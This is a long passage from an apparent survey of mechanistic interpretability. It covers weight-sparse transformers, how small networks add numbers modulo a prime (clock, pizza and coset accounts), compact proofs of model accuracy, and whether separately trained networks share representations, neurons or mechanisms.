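A later experiment used neither pruning nor hand-picked tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model explain when a single weight matters. They set the weight to zero, ran the network on a body of text and recorded where its predictions changed most. They then gave these passages to the language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python tests, such as whether the current word is "import" or "from".

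They scored each test by restoring the weight only in the places the test picked out. Suppose the network's loss is 2.000 normally and 2.010 without the weight. If restoring the weight only in those places lowers the loss to 2.001, the test has recovered 90% of the weight's effect. To pass, a test had to recover at least 75% this way and at most 25% when the weight was restored everywhere else instead, and it could apply to no more than half the text. The researchers then repeated the scoring on new text, because a test might fit the original passages by chance.

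| Network | Weights explained on the original text | On one new sample | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

All the percentages are for nonzero weights in MLP layers. The two story networks are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The reliable rate was about six times higher in the sparse one. Using a different language model to write the tests changed the rates by as much as 30 percentage points but didn't change the ranking of the four networks.

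Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse networks still had no reliable explanation. Some hardly affect the loss, so there is little to explain. Others may respond to something that a short test on nearby words can't express, such as whether a phrase refers to a person. Even a test that passes shows only when a weight matters, not what it computes. The low rates for dense networks don't show that those networks lack mechanisms. If a dense network's features are spread over many neurons, tests of single weights would miss them.

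An explanation of every weight is not a compact description either. The line of code that tests for "import" or "from" is 48 characters long, or 384 bits. The weight it explains takes about 24 bits, with 16 for its value and about 8 for its position, because about one weight in 100 is nonzero in the sparse Python model. The explanation is therefore about sixteen times longer than the weight. A shorter account would need rules that cover many weights at once. For example, one neuron in the model that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights. Several of them matter for numbers of a particular length, such as one, two or three digits, so "detects numbers" summarises most of what they do together.

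### Sparse models as evidence about ordinary ones

Gao and colleagues hope that sparse and dense models share many of the same circuits. Their best evidence comes from a task in which the model closes a list of numbers with one square bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. In the sparse model, an attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens, but only 0.05 among 40. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a simple one. The full sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

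The researchers also built "bridges" between a dense model and a sparse one. A bridge is a pair of simple functions, trained alongside the sparse model, that translate each model's activations into the other's. Training also rewards good predictions when the calculation starts in one model and finishes in the other. When the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other type of mark. A similar edit, for whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect.

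Ordinary models may also be less tangled than researchers once thought. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that MLP neurons in language models give as sparse a description as the features that sparse autoencoders find. If so, researchers could trace some circuits in ordinary models directly through the neurons.

Someone who doubts that sparse models are informative can point out that two networks can agree on every input and still compute the answer differently. A mistake about long lists that the sparse and dense models share therefore only suggests that they work the same way. The bridges are better evidence, because they connect the models' internals. But training pushes the sparse model to match the dense one's activations, and two successful edits don't show that the models reach those activations by the same steps. A dense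 model could also have abilities that no sparse model of practical size can match. Gao and colleagues themselves say that more capable models may perform complex tasks "in ways that fundamentally defy simple description".

For now, sparse models seem most useful as a source of hypotheses. Researchers can use an account of a sparse circuit to predict an unexpected mistake, check whether an ordinary model makes it, and then look for the same steps inside that model. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the developers calls having to train special models a downside, which they accept because it makes the circuits so clean.

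The two experiments also suggest different views on whether order is worth having. Kumar and colleagues expect orderly networks to generalise and learn better, which would give companies a reason to want them even if nobody studied their internals. In OpenAI's experiment, order made the models worse for their size and far more expensive. If these results are typical, companies will keep training dense models, and researchers will have to explain those models.

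## How small networks add numbers modulo a prime

Researchers have explained one ordinary dense network almost completely, a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. It has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and about 226,000 weights. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. After a long delay it also got the rest right, a pattern known as grokking. Other groups have since tried to generalise the explanation, so this network is a good test of whether studying single mechanisms can lead to a general description.

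### Adding by rotation

The network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. For a modulus p and a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/p. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and a sum past a full turn wraps around automatically.

The calculation has three steps. I write w for 2πk/p:

1. The embedding, which is the learned code for each number, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) for a few frequencies.
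2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these and combine the products into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. The final weights give every candidate answer c a score, which is approximately

   score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), summed over the frequencies k

Each cosine equals 1 if c is the right answer. The real network gives each frequency its own coefficient, but the coefficients are similar in size.

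Most of what a transformer does is addition, but its attention heads can do the multiplication in the second step. A head multiplies what it copies from a token by the attention it gives that token. Nanda and colleagues found that in two of the four heads, both factors were waves of the same frequency, so their outputs contained products such as cos(wa)cos(wb). The other two heads only amplified the embeddings.

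Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, so the right answer is 1. With k = 1, each number is about 51.4 degrees from the next. The angles of 3 and 5 are about 154.3 and 257.1 degrees, and they add up to 411.4, which is one full turn plus 51.4, the angle of 1. The scores are:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
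| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer would still score highest, but 0 and 2 would score 0.62. Every frequency gives some wrong answers high scores, and the other frequencies give those answers lower scores. For example, with modulus 113, frequency 14 gives an answer that is off by 8 a score of 0.998, while frequency 35 gives it −0.990.

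### How much the formula covers

The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A formula with one coefficient for each frequency accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. There are about 1.4 million scores, one for each of 113 candidate answers to each of 12,769 input pairs.

Nanda and colleagues also tested the account by intervening on the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, and keeping only these five lowered it by 70%. In another test, they replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using sines and cosines of a single frequency. The loss rose by only 3%, and the accuracy didn't change.

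The network performs better without the parts that the formula omits, so those parts are probably leftovers from training. They aren't needed to explain how the network adds, though an exact description of its weights would have to include them.

Four more networks with different random starting weights used the same algorithm, with three or four frequencies each. No frequency appeared in more than two of the five networks. Five frequencies can be chosen from the 56 distinct ones in about 3.8 million ways, so specifying a set of five takes about 22 bits. The rest of the algorithm is common to all five networks. For this architecture, work on single neurons led to a short general description, with a few details to fill in for each network.

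### The clock and the pizza

This description does not hold for a slightly different architecture. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention was constant. They call the algorithm described above the "clock". A network with constant attention can't use its attention heads to multiply, and they found that it used a different algorithm, which they call the "pizza".

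Like the clock, the pizza places a and b on a circle, but it then takes the midpoint between them. In the example with p = 7, 3 and 5 add up to 1, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 4. The midpoint of any other pair that adds up to 1 lies either in the same direction or in exactly the opposite one, so all these midpoints are on one line through the centre. Each other sum has its own line, and the network finds the sum by computing which line the midpoint is on. This requires an absolute value instead of a multiplication, and neurons that replace negative totals with zero can easily compute absolute values.

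The pizza has a blind spot. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is the centre too, although the sums differ. In general, the further apart a and b are on the circle, the weaker the signal, and the score for each frequency becomes

|cos(πk(a−b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p)

In the example, the extra factor lowers the right answer's total from 3 to 1.75 and raises the best wrong answer's from −0.5 to 0.22.

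Zhong and colleagues used this factor to tell the algorithms apart. They measured "distance irrelevance", which is close to 0 if the right answer's score depends mainly on the distance between a and b, and close to 1 if the distance hardly matters. It was 0.17 for a network with constant attention and 0.85 for an ordinary one. When they kept only one of the constant-attention network's circles at a time, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in its scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. This network got 32.8% of the sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, because the circles fail on different sums.

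Networks switched sharply between the two algorithms as the researchers varied network width and attention strength. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others arranged the numbers on lines or more complicated curves. This variety makes a general description seem less likely, because the task and the training data were the same throughout.

### Whether they are one algorithm

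McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks use one abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about finding a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on, so the number must be 10, the only one on both lists.

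A prime such as 113 has no factors besides 1 and itself, so this method doesn't apply exactly. But each frequency still narrows the answer to a group of candidates that score about equally highly, and only the right answer belongs to every group. The groups serve the same purpose as cosets, the lists of numbers with equal remainders, so McCracken and colleagues call them approximate cosets.

They also prove that the number of random frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For the modulus 113, their formula implies that seven random frequencies give at least an even chance that the right answer will outscore every wrong one by more than a quarter of the right answer's score. Doubling the modulus raises the number of frequencies needed to eight. The number that trained networks used also grew roughly logarithmically.

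Each first-layer neuron computes a total from the two numbers being added, a and b, and replaces it with zero if it is negative. The main evidence comes from McCracken and colleagues, who found that this total is usually close to a wave in a plus a wave in b of the same frequency. In many training settings, they could replace the totals with such sums without lowering the network's accuracy. The later layers of deeper transformers were more complicated and also needed waves in a + b.

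Many of the same researchers wrote a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They downloaded networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and compared the first-layer totals for all pairs of inputs. These totals should lie on a circle in a true clock, but they formed a filled disc in both the "clock" and the "pizza" network. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of their variation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that true clocks don't occur naturally in the first layer.

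When the researchers compared hundreds of networks, those with ordinary attention and those with constant attention were similar but still statistically distinguishable on every measure. Some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also contained a wave in a + b. Another design, which feeds the codes for a and b into the neurons side by side, produced a doughnut-shaped surface in four dimensions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same family because flattening the doughnut in the right way gives the disc.

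Whether this is one algorithm depends on how much detail the word "algorithm" covers. McCracken and colleagues point out that we would still say two programs use the same algorithm if they carry out the same search with different data structures. Their abstract version may be enough for a general account of how networks add, but predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires the details. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the constant-attention network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to zero at particular distances between a and b, while the ordinary network's accuracy didn't depend on the distance.

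### Networks that learn other groups

The numbers modulo p form a group under addition. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) gives the standard definition of a group as a set with an operation that has an identity (here, 0), in which every element has an inverse that undoes it and the placement of brackets doesn't matter. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, whose operation is to carry out one rearrangement after another. If the explanation of modular addition is general, something like it should hold for networks that learn this group.

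Chughtai and co-authors proposed in 2023 that the rotation method for modular addition extends to other groups, such as the rearrangements of a set of objects. A rotation is a simple kind of matrix, and every group can be represented by matrices. On their account, a network trained to combine two rearrangements turns them into matrices, multiplies the matrices and picks the answer whose matrix best fits the product. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, by Stander and co-authors, examined the same kind of network and argued instead that its neurons sort the rearrangements into cosets, for instance by whether a rearrangement moves the first object to the third place.

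Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both research teams had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had worked out how the neurons combine. Each circuit uses a small set of vectors, which the matrices only rearrange. One common circuit has five vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions, and the network needs a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs.

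This also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of this group much more often than another four-dimensional one, a question Chughtai and co-authors had left open. The less often learned representation needs at least ten vectors, so its circuit takes 100 neurons instead of 25.

Wu and colleagues also show that an incomplete account can easily pass a causal test. Stander and co-authors had supported their explanation by intervening on networks. When Wu and colleagues made the same interventions on a network that couldn't have been using the coset algorithm, the results pointed in the same direction. Although the tests could have ruled the explanation out, passing them was only weak evidence for it. This is a concern for any attempt to catalogue the mechanisms of a language model, because nobody knows the right answer in advance.

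### Where the frequencies come from

A theorist hoping to derive the algorithm without examining a trained network might start from the margin, the gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong answer's score. In the example with p = 7, using all three frequencies gives a margin of 3.5, while using k = 1 alone gives 0.38. Tripling the score from k = 1 would raise that margin to only 1.13.

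Morwani and co-authors (2023) studied networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their summed inputs. McCracken and colleagues report that, for these networks, the solution with the largest margin uses every frequency (all 56 for the modulus 113). The use of sines and cosines therefore follows from the training objective, if training favours large margins.

The transformers that Nanda and colleagues studied used only three to eight frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer learn every frequency if the encoding of the inputs is fixed. If training can adjust the encoding, or if the network has another layer, it learns only a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

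Kunin and co-authors (2025) instead derived the order in which training finds the frequencies. They analysed two-layer networks that start from very small weights and again square their totals. These networks learn the frequencies one at a time, beginning with the one strongest in the code for the inputs.

In the usual encoding, where each number has its own input, all frequencies are equally strong. If the modulus is prime, the task doesn't favour any of them either. Multiplying every number by 2, for example, turns each correct sum into another correct sum, but it also turns each frequency into a different one. No theory could therefore predict from the task alone that a network will use 14 and 35. The choice has to come from chance in the starting weights or the selection of training examples. Zhong and colleagues similarly suspect that the winning frequencies are those that happen to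 have an advantage at the start. The theory can supply the general form of the mechanism, but the 22 bits have to come from looking at the network.

### Proofs as a test of explanations

The disputes over clocks, pizzas and cosets went on partly because there was no agreed way to score an explanation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose testing an explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. The proof is largely a calculation on the network's weights. Running the network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy, but this brute-force proof is very long. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof that still guarantees a high accuracy.

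Gross and colleagues used explanations of how networks work to shorten proofs about 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one attention head, which gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies what it attends to. The brute-force proof has to check all 64⁴ (nearly 17 million) sequences. A shorter proof uses the fact that the network's output is a sum of separate paths, and checks combinations of at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation.

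Wu and colleagues applied the same test to 100 networks that had learned the rearrangements of five objects. Here are the average results:

| Task | Proof | Work compared with brute force | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of four | Brute force | 1 | 99.9% |
| Largest of four | Separate paths | About 1/4,000,000 | 95.3% |
| Largest of four | Fuller explanation | About 1/67,000,000 | 70.2% |
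| Rearrangements | Brute force | 1 | 100% |
| Rearrangements | Sets of vectors | About 1/3 | 50.4% |

Although the average for the rearrangements was 50.4%, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and close to nothing for about half. The coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any of the 100. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks with weak guarantees departed from the rearrangement explanation, for example because some neuron pairs were missing. They therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks.

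The test is strict because a proof has to assume the worst about every weight that the explanation leaves out. In the networks that pick the largest number, these weights do little harm in practice. But a proof can't rule out that they all push towards the same wrong answer, and the possible errors grow as they pass from one component to the next. A good guarantee is therefore much more informative than a poor one, which can mean either that the explanation is wrong or only that the proof was too cautious.

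Yip and co-authors (2024) used a proof to explain a step in modular addition that earlier accounts had left unexplained. According to Wu and colleagues, Yip's team found that the neurons in effect carry out numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin strips. Each neuron contributes one strip, and together they approximate a smooth wave that no single neuron computes. This finding let Yip and co-authors bound the network's error in linear time, meaning that the work grows only in proportion to the size of the problem.

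### What carries over to natural data

Modular addition shows that ordinary training can produce a network with a short description, even though its weights look complicated at first. Such a description can still be hard to find. Although the task can be stated in one line, specialists were still revising the explanation of how networks solve it nearly three years after Nanda and colleagues published their version.

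Almost everything else about this case made the network easier to analyse than a language model. The researchers knew the rule it had to learn and could list every input. It had only one task, so its neurons didn't have to serve thousands of unrelated mechanisms. The task also has an exact symmetry, which lets theorists derive the sines and cosines the network uses. Most of what people write about has no such symmetry and no known short rule. Nanda and colleagues warn that larger models use more and bigger circuits, and that their own analysis took a lot of manual work.

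At least one language model does something similar. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and co-authors on Llama-3.1-8B, which uses one addition mechanism both for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. Although the model learned from natural text, both tasks are arithmetic.

More convincing evidence would come from a skill with no known formula, such as judging whether a sentence is sarcastic. Theorists would have to predict the form of the mechanism from the statistics of the text, and researchers would then have to find it in several separately trained models, differing in only a few details. A compact proof for even one such mechanism would show that the weights left out of the explanation don't matter. At present, the worst-case errors would probably grow too fast for such a proof in a model with dozens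 of layers.

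## Whether separately trained networks learn the same internals

If separately trained networks share a mechanism, researchers can describe it once and add a few details for each network, rather than write a new description for every one. Nanda and colleagues trained five networks to add modulo 113, and one account covered all five, with only the frequencies to be specified for each network.

Universality is the claim that separately trained networks learn the same features, circuits or representations. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four ways two networks can be alike. They may give the same outputs, reach them by the same steps, hold the same information in their activations, or have individual parts that match. Most measurements so far compare information or parts, and few compare the steps.

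### Comparing two representations

Researchers can't simply compare activations entry by entry. The networks may have different numbers of neurons, and even two of the same size have no reason to put the same feature in the same place. What researchers can compare is how each network relates the inputs to one another. A kernel does this by giving every pair of inputs a similarity score:

K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ)

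Here f(x) is the list of activations for input x, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose one network represents a cat as (1, 0), a dog as (0.8, 0.6) and a truck as (0, 1), and another represents them as (0, 0, 1), (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (1, 0, 0). The lists differ, but in both networks the score is 0.8 for cat and dog, 0.6 for dog and truck, and 0 for cat and truck. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a common measure of how well two complete tables of such scores agree.

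Mutual nearest neighbours is a looser measure, which ignores the scores and looks only at which inputs are closest:

agreement = (1/n) Σ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the k nearest neighbours of input i in the two networks, and n is the number of inputs. If k is 2 and the cat's neighbours are dog and fox in one network but dog and rabbit in the other, the cat contributes one half. Two unrelated networks would score about k/(n − 1).

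### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used this measure to compare 78 vision models. The models that did well on many tasks resembled each other, while the weak ones varied more. The researchers then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The score measured whether pictures with similar activations had captions with similar activations. The better a language model was at predicting text, the greater its similarity to the vision models.

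Huh and colleagues propose the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks with different designs, objectives and kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and larger models infer more of that world from them.

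The highest agreement between a vision model and a language model was 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, so on average the two models shared fewer than two of each input's ten nearest neighbours. This is far above the chance level of about 0.01, but Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a major difference.

The trend with model size also depends on the measure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that large networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. When there are few inputs and many activations per input, even random activations get a CKA score well above zero. Depth can also inflate the score, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers that could match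 by chance, and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that captions no longer belonged to their pictures, and computed the best match again. They repeated this many times to find a threshold τ that shuffled pairs exceed only about 5% of the time. The corrected score is

(observed − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below τ. An observed score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes about 0.17.

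They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between agreement and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when agreement was measured with CKA, but stayed near 0.85 when it was measured with mutual nearest neighbours. They conclude that better models increasingly agree about which inputs are close to each other, but not about the distances between them.

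CKA compares exact similarities across the whole set of inputs, while mutual nearest neighbours compares only which inputs are closest to each other. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two differences with a measure that spans the whole set but ignores exact distances. For each network, it links all the inputs into a single tree with the smallest possible total length, then counts the links that two networks' trees share. Agreement on this measure still generally rose with model size. The measure isn't fully independent of mutual nearest neighbours, though, because the tree always includes each input's link to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree.

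You et al. then gave less credit to shared links whose lengths differed, and agreement fell at almost the same rate for neighbourhoods and trees. At one setting, where a link counts for about 37% if the two lengths differ by 1% and for almost nothing if they differ by 10%, only about 6% of the original agreement remained. Some fall was inevitable under such a strict standard, but the trend with model size also flattened, which is better evidence that the distances aren't converging.

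Measured agreement also depends on the number of pictures. In a set of only 1,024, the nearest neighbour of a car may be another vehicle for both models, because the set contains nothing closer. In a larger set, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make for the language model. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the set from 1,024 pairs to 15 million, and agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When they instead counted the nearest 1% of the set as neighbours, agreement hardly changed. Vision and language models seem to share broad categories but arrange the contents of each category differently.

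Models that take the same kind of input agree much more closely. On the enlarged sets, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. In another of Koepke and colleagues' tests, six language models ranked the similarities between captions within a category in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This agreement is more relevant to the length of a description than the comparison between pictures and text, because an account of how one language model arranges captions about dogs would probably cover much of how another does.

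### Neurons and features

Agreement is much lower for individual neurons. Gurnee and colleagues compared five versions of GPT-2 Medium, an older language model, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. For each neuron in one version, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated best with it over 100 million tokens. With so many candidates, some neurons will match by chance, so the researchers subtracted the best correlation they could get with random mixtures of neurons. They called a neuron universal if the average difference was above 0.5.

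Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. About 1.3% also passed in a small Pythia model, and about 4.2% in GPT-2 Small. The threshold is arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, but the conditions favoured finding matches, since only the random seed changed.

The universal neurons usually had a clear meaning. Some responded to a particular letter, and others to medical text or to a comma in the previous token. They also tended to have large weights, which suggests that they matter, because weight decay would have shrunk weights that did nothing useful. A catalogue of universal neurons might therefore explain more than 1.3% of the network's behaviour, although the correlations don't measure how much.

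Two networks with few matching neurons could still have the same features, spread over their neurons in different ways. Sparse autoencoders might reveal this, but first they would have to give consistent results on a single network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested their consistency by training autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired up the dictionary entries to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted an entry as shared if the direction that detects the feature and the direction that rebuilds the activations each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the corresponding direction in the paired entry.

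Paulo and Belrose compared two autoencoders for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Each had about 131,000 entries, and they shared only 30% of them. Two autoencoders for a Pythia model with 160 million weights had about 33,000 entries each and shared 42%. Even across nine autoencoders for the Pythia model, about 35% of the entries appeared in only one. Some of these entries had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases.

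Both autoencoders were trained on the same network, so these percentages measure how consistent the method is. Its inconsistency makes it hard to compare two networks by training an autoencoder on each. If 30% of the entries matched, the networks might differ greatly or not at all. Autoencoders that penalise the size of the coefficients gave more consistent results than a newer kind that keeps a fixed number of entries active.

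In experiments reported in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that recurred across seeds carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict text. The other features made little difference individually, but they reflected low-dimensional subspaces that did recur. Different features can span the same subspace, just as two maps of a field can use different axes. A description of subspaces might therefore apply to more than one autoencoder even where a list of single features does not.

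### Weights and outputs

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) claim that separately trained networks share structure in their weights. They analysed more than 1,200 models, comparing only models of the same architecture. For each layer, they subtracted the average weights and looked for a few directions that captured most of the remaining variation. They could then approximate a model by storing how far it lay along each shared direction.

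The analysis of about 500 vision transformers used 16 directions per layer. Rebuilding five models that had played no part in finding the directions lowered their average accuracy from 91.3% to 87.8%. New classifiers were also trained by adjusting only their positions along the shared directions, which took about 10,000 numbers instead of 86 million. Their accuracy was 90.1% instead of 92.8% on a dataset of small photographs in a hundred classes, and 90.1% instead of 98.8% on flowers. If the directions are already known, this shortens the description greatly but leaves a substantial list of errors for the flowers.

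But many of these models weren't trained separately from the start. The collection includes 500 sets of small adjustments to a single Mistral model and 50 fine-tuned versions of LLaMA. Models that begin from the same trained weights may well change in similar directions. The best evidence for universality comes from nine image classifiers that Kaushik and colleagues describe as trained from scratch on different datasets. Rebuilding them from shared directions lowered their average accuracy from 81.00% to 77.91%. This result is promising, but the sample is small, and most of what distinguishes the networks remains in the coefficients, which nobody has interpreted.

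Separately trained networks can be even more alike in their outputs. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. If the procedure adds no further randomness, the starting noise determines the picture. In 2023, Zhang and co-authors gave the same noise to diffusion models with different architectures, and the pictures were often nearly identical. The models had evidently learned similar functions, but they might still compute them differently, as the two networks that produced the same skull did.

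### Shared data, shared training or a shared world

Separately trained networks might learn the same internals because they learned from the same data, because training favours the same kind of solution, or because any good predictor has to capture the structure of the world. The GPT-2 experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because its five models had all three factors in common. To distinguish between them, researchers have to change one factor and keep the others fixed.

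Kadkhodaie and co-authors trained pairs of diffusion models on photographs of faces, with no photograph in both training sets. With few photographs, each model reproduced the ones it had seen. With enough photographs, the two models turned the same noise into nearly the same new face. Shared examples can't explain this match, but both sets were samples of the same kind of picture. Training bias must also contribute, because a model that minimised its training loss perfectly would only reproduce its own photographs.

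In the skull experiment, evolution and gradient descent produced networks that draw the same picture but have very different internals, so the task alone didn't determine the internals. Huh and colleagues suggest that ordinary training is biased towards simple solutions, and that this bias grows with model size. If so, large networks trained by gradient descent could resemble each other more than they resemble an evolved network.

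The comparison between pictures and text is the best test of a shared world, because the two kinds of model receive different inputs and usually have different objectives. Huh and colleagues support this explanation with a mathematical argument. They consider a network that learns to tell which observations occur close together in time. Under certain conditions, its ideal representation satisfies

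f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + constant

The ratio is how much more often a occurs near b than chance predicts. If red and orange occur together twice as often as chance predicts, the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is about 0.69. If every event had exactly one picture and exactly one description, the ratios would be the same for pictures and text, so the kernels would match too. To illustrate this, the researchers built representations of colours from how often colours occur together in images and compared them with representations from language models. Both arrangements resembled the way people perceive colours.

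Real pictures and sentences don't correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech." They found that more detailed captions improved agreement between vision and language models. Koepke and colleagues found the same, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words, when agreement was still well below that between two vision models. Sparse captions therefore don't explain the whole gap.

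People also chose what to photograph and what to write about, so agreement between networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text may partly reflect human interests. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across different kinds of data but argues that the Platonic interpretation is unmotivated. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations can't establish what a representation is about. An activation pattern that occurs both for dogs and for foxes seen at dusk could represent dogs and sometimes misrepresent foxes, or it could represent anything that looks like a dog.

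The reason networks agree affects how short a description of them can be. A bias towards simple solutions would be a short principle that covers many networks. But if networks agree because they have all learned about the same complicated world, what they share could be as hard to summarise as Lillicrap and Kording expect. For example, one description would cover two networks that had memorised the same encyclopedia, but it would be as long as the encyclopedia.

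### Similar geometry and different mechanisms

A kernel records which inputs a network treats as similar, but not how the network computes those similarities. Neural collapse leaves the classes equally spaced, so two classifiers trained on the same images would have almost the same kernel at the last hidden layer, apart from scale. This would be true even if one recognised dogs by their heads and the other by the grass around them.

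The "clock" and "pizza" networks for modular addition also had much the same geometry in their first layer, but damage affected them differently.

Model stitching is a more demanding test than comparing kernels. Researchers pass an input through the early layers of one network, translate the activations with a simple learned function and feed them into the later layers of another. If the combined network performs well, the later layers can use the other network's early activations. Huh and colleagues cite a study by Lenc and Vedaldi in which this worked for two vision models, one trained to recognise objects and the other places. Early layers were easier to exchange than later ones. Even when stitching works, the two networks' early layers could extract the same information by different steps.

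To test whether two separately trained networks share a mechanism, researchers could start with a mechanism they have already explained in one of them. They would use ordinary inputs to fit a translation between the two networks' activations. If the mechanism is shared, the translation should locate the same variables in the second network, and the explanation should predict what happens when researchers edit those variables on new inputs. They would also need to try the procedure on small networks known to use different algorithms, where it should fail. Without that control, a flexible translation could make almost any two networks appear to match.

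Researchers could report the result as a description length, meaning the number of extra bits needed to explain the second network given a full account of the first. A small number would mean that the networks share mechanisms as well as geometry. Repeating the measurement on networks trained on different data, and then on networks with different architectures, would show how far the sharing extends. None of these studies provides such a figure for language models.

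## Whether mechanisms can be separated from one another

A full account of a mechanism in one network can shorten the description of a second network only if the mechanism can be understood on its own. The positions differ on whether it can.

Olah and colleagues' approach requires parts that a researcher can remove or edit while the rest of the network works as before. The quantization model also assumes that the units are indivisible. Lillicrap and Kording's view gives no reason to expect such clean divisions, since training on a complicated world could spread each piece of knowledge over weights that also store many others. Simon and colleagues hope to use the data and the training process to derive when circuits stay within a few components. If training determines how orderly a network is, the same skill should separate cleanly in some networks and not in others.

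Mechanisms could be separate in two senses. They might occupy different neurons, or they might share neurons and still be distinct, as radio stations share the air but a receiver can pick out any one of them. Much of the evidence against the first kind of separation does not rule out the second.

### Five features in two dimensions

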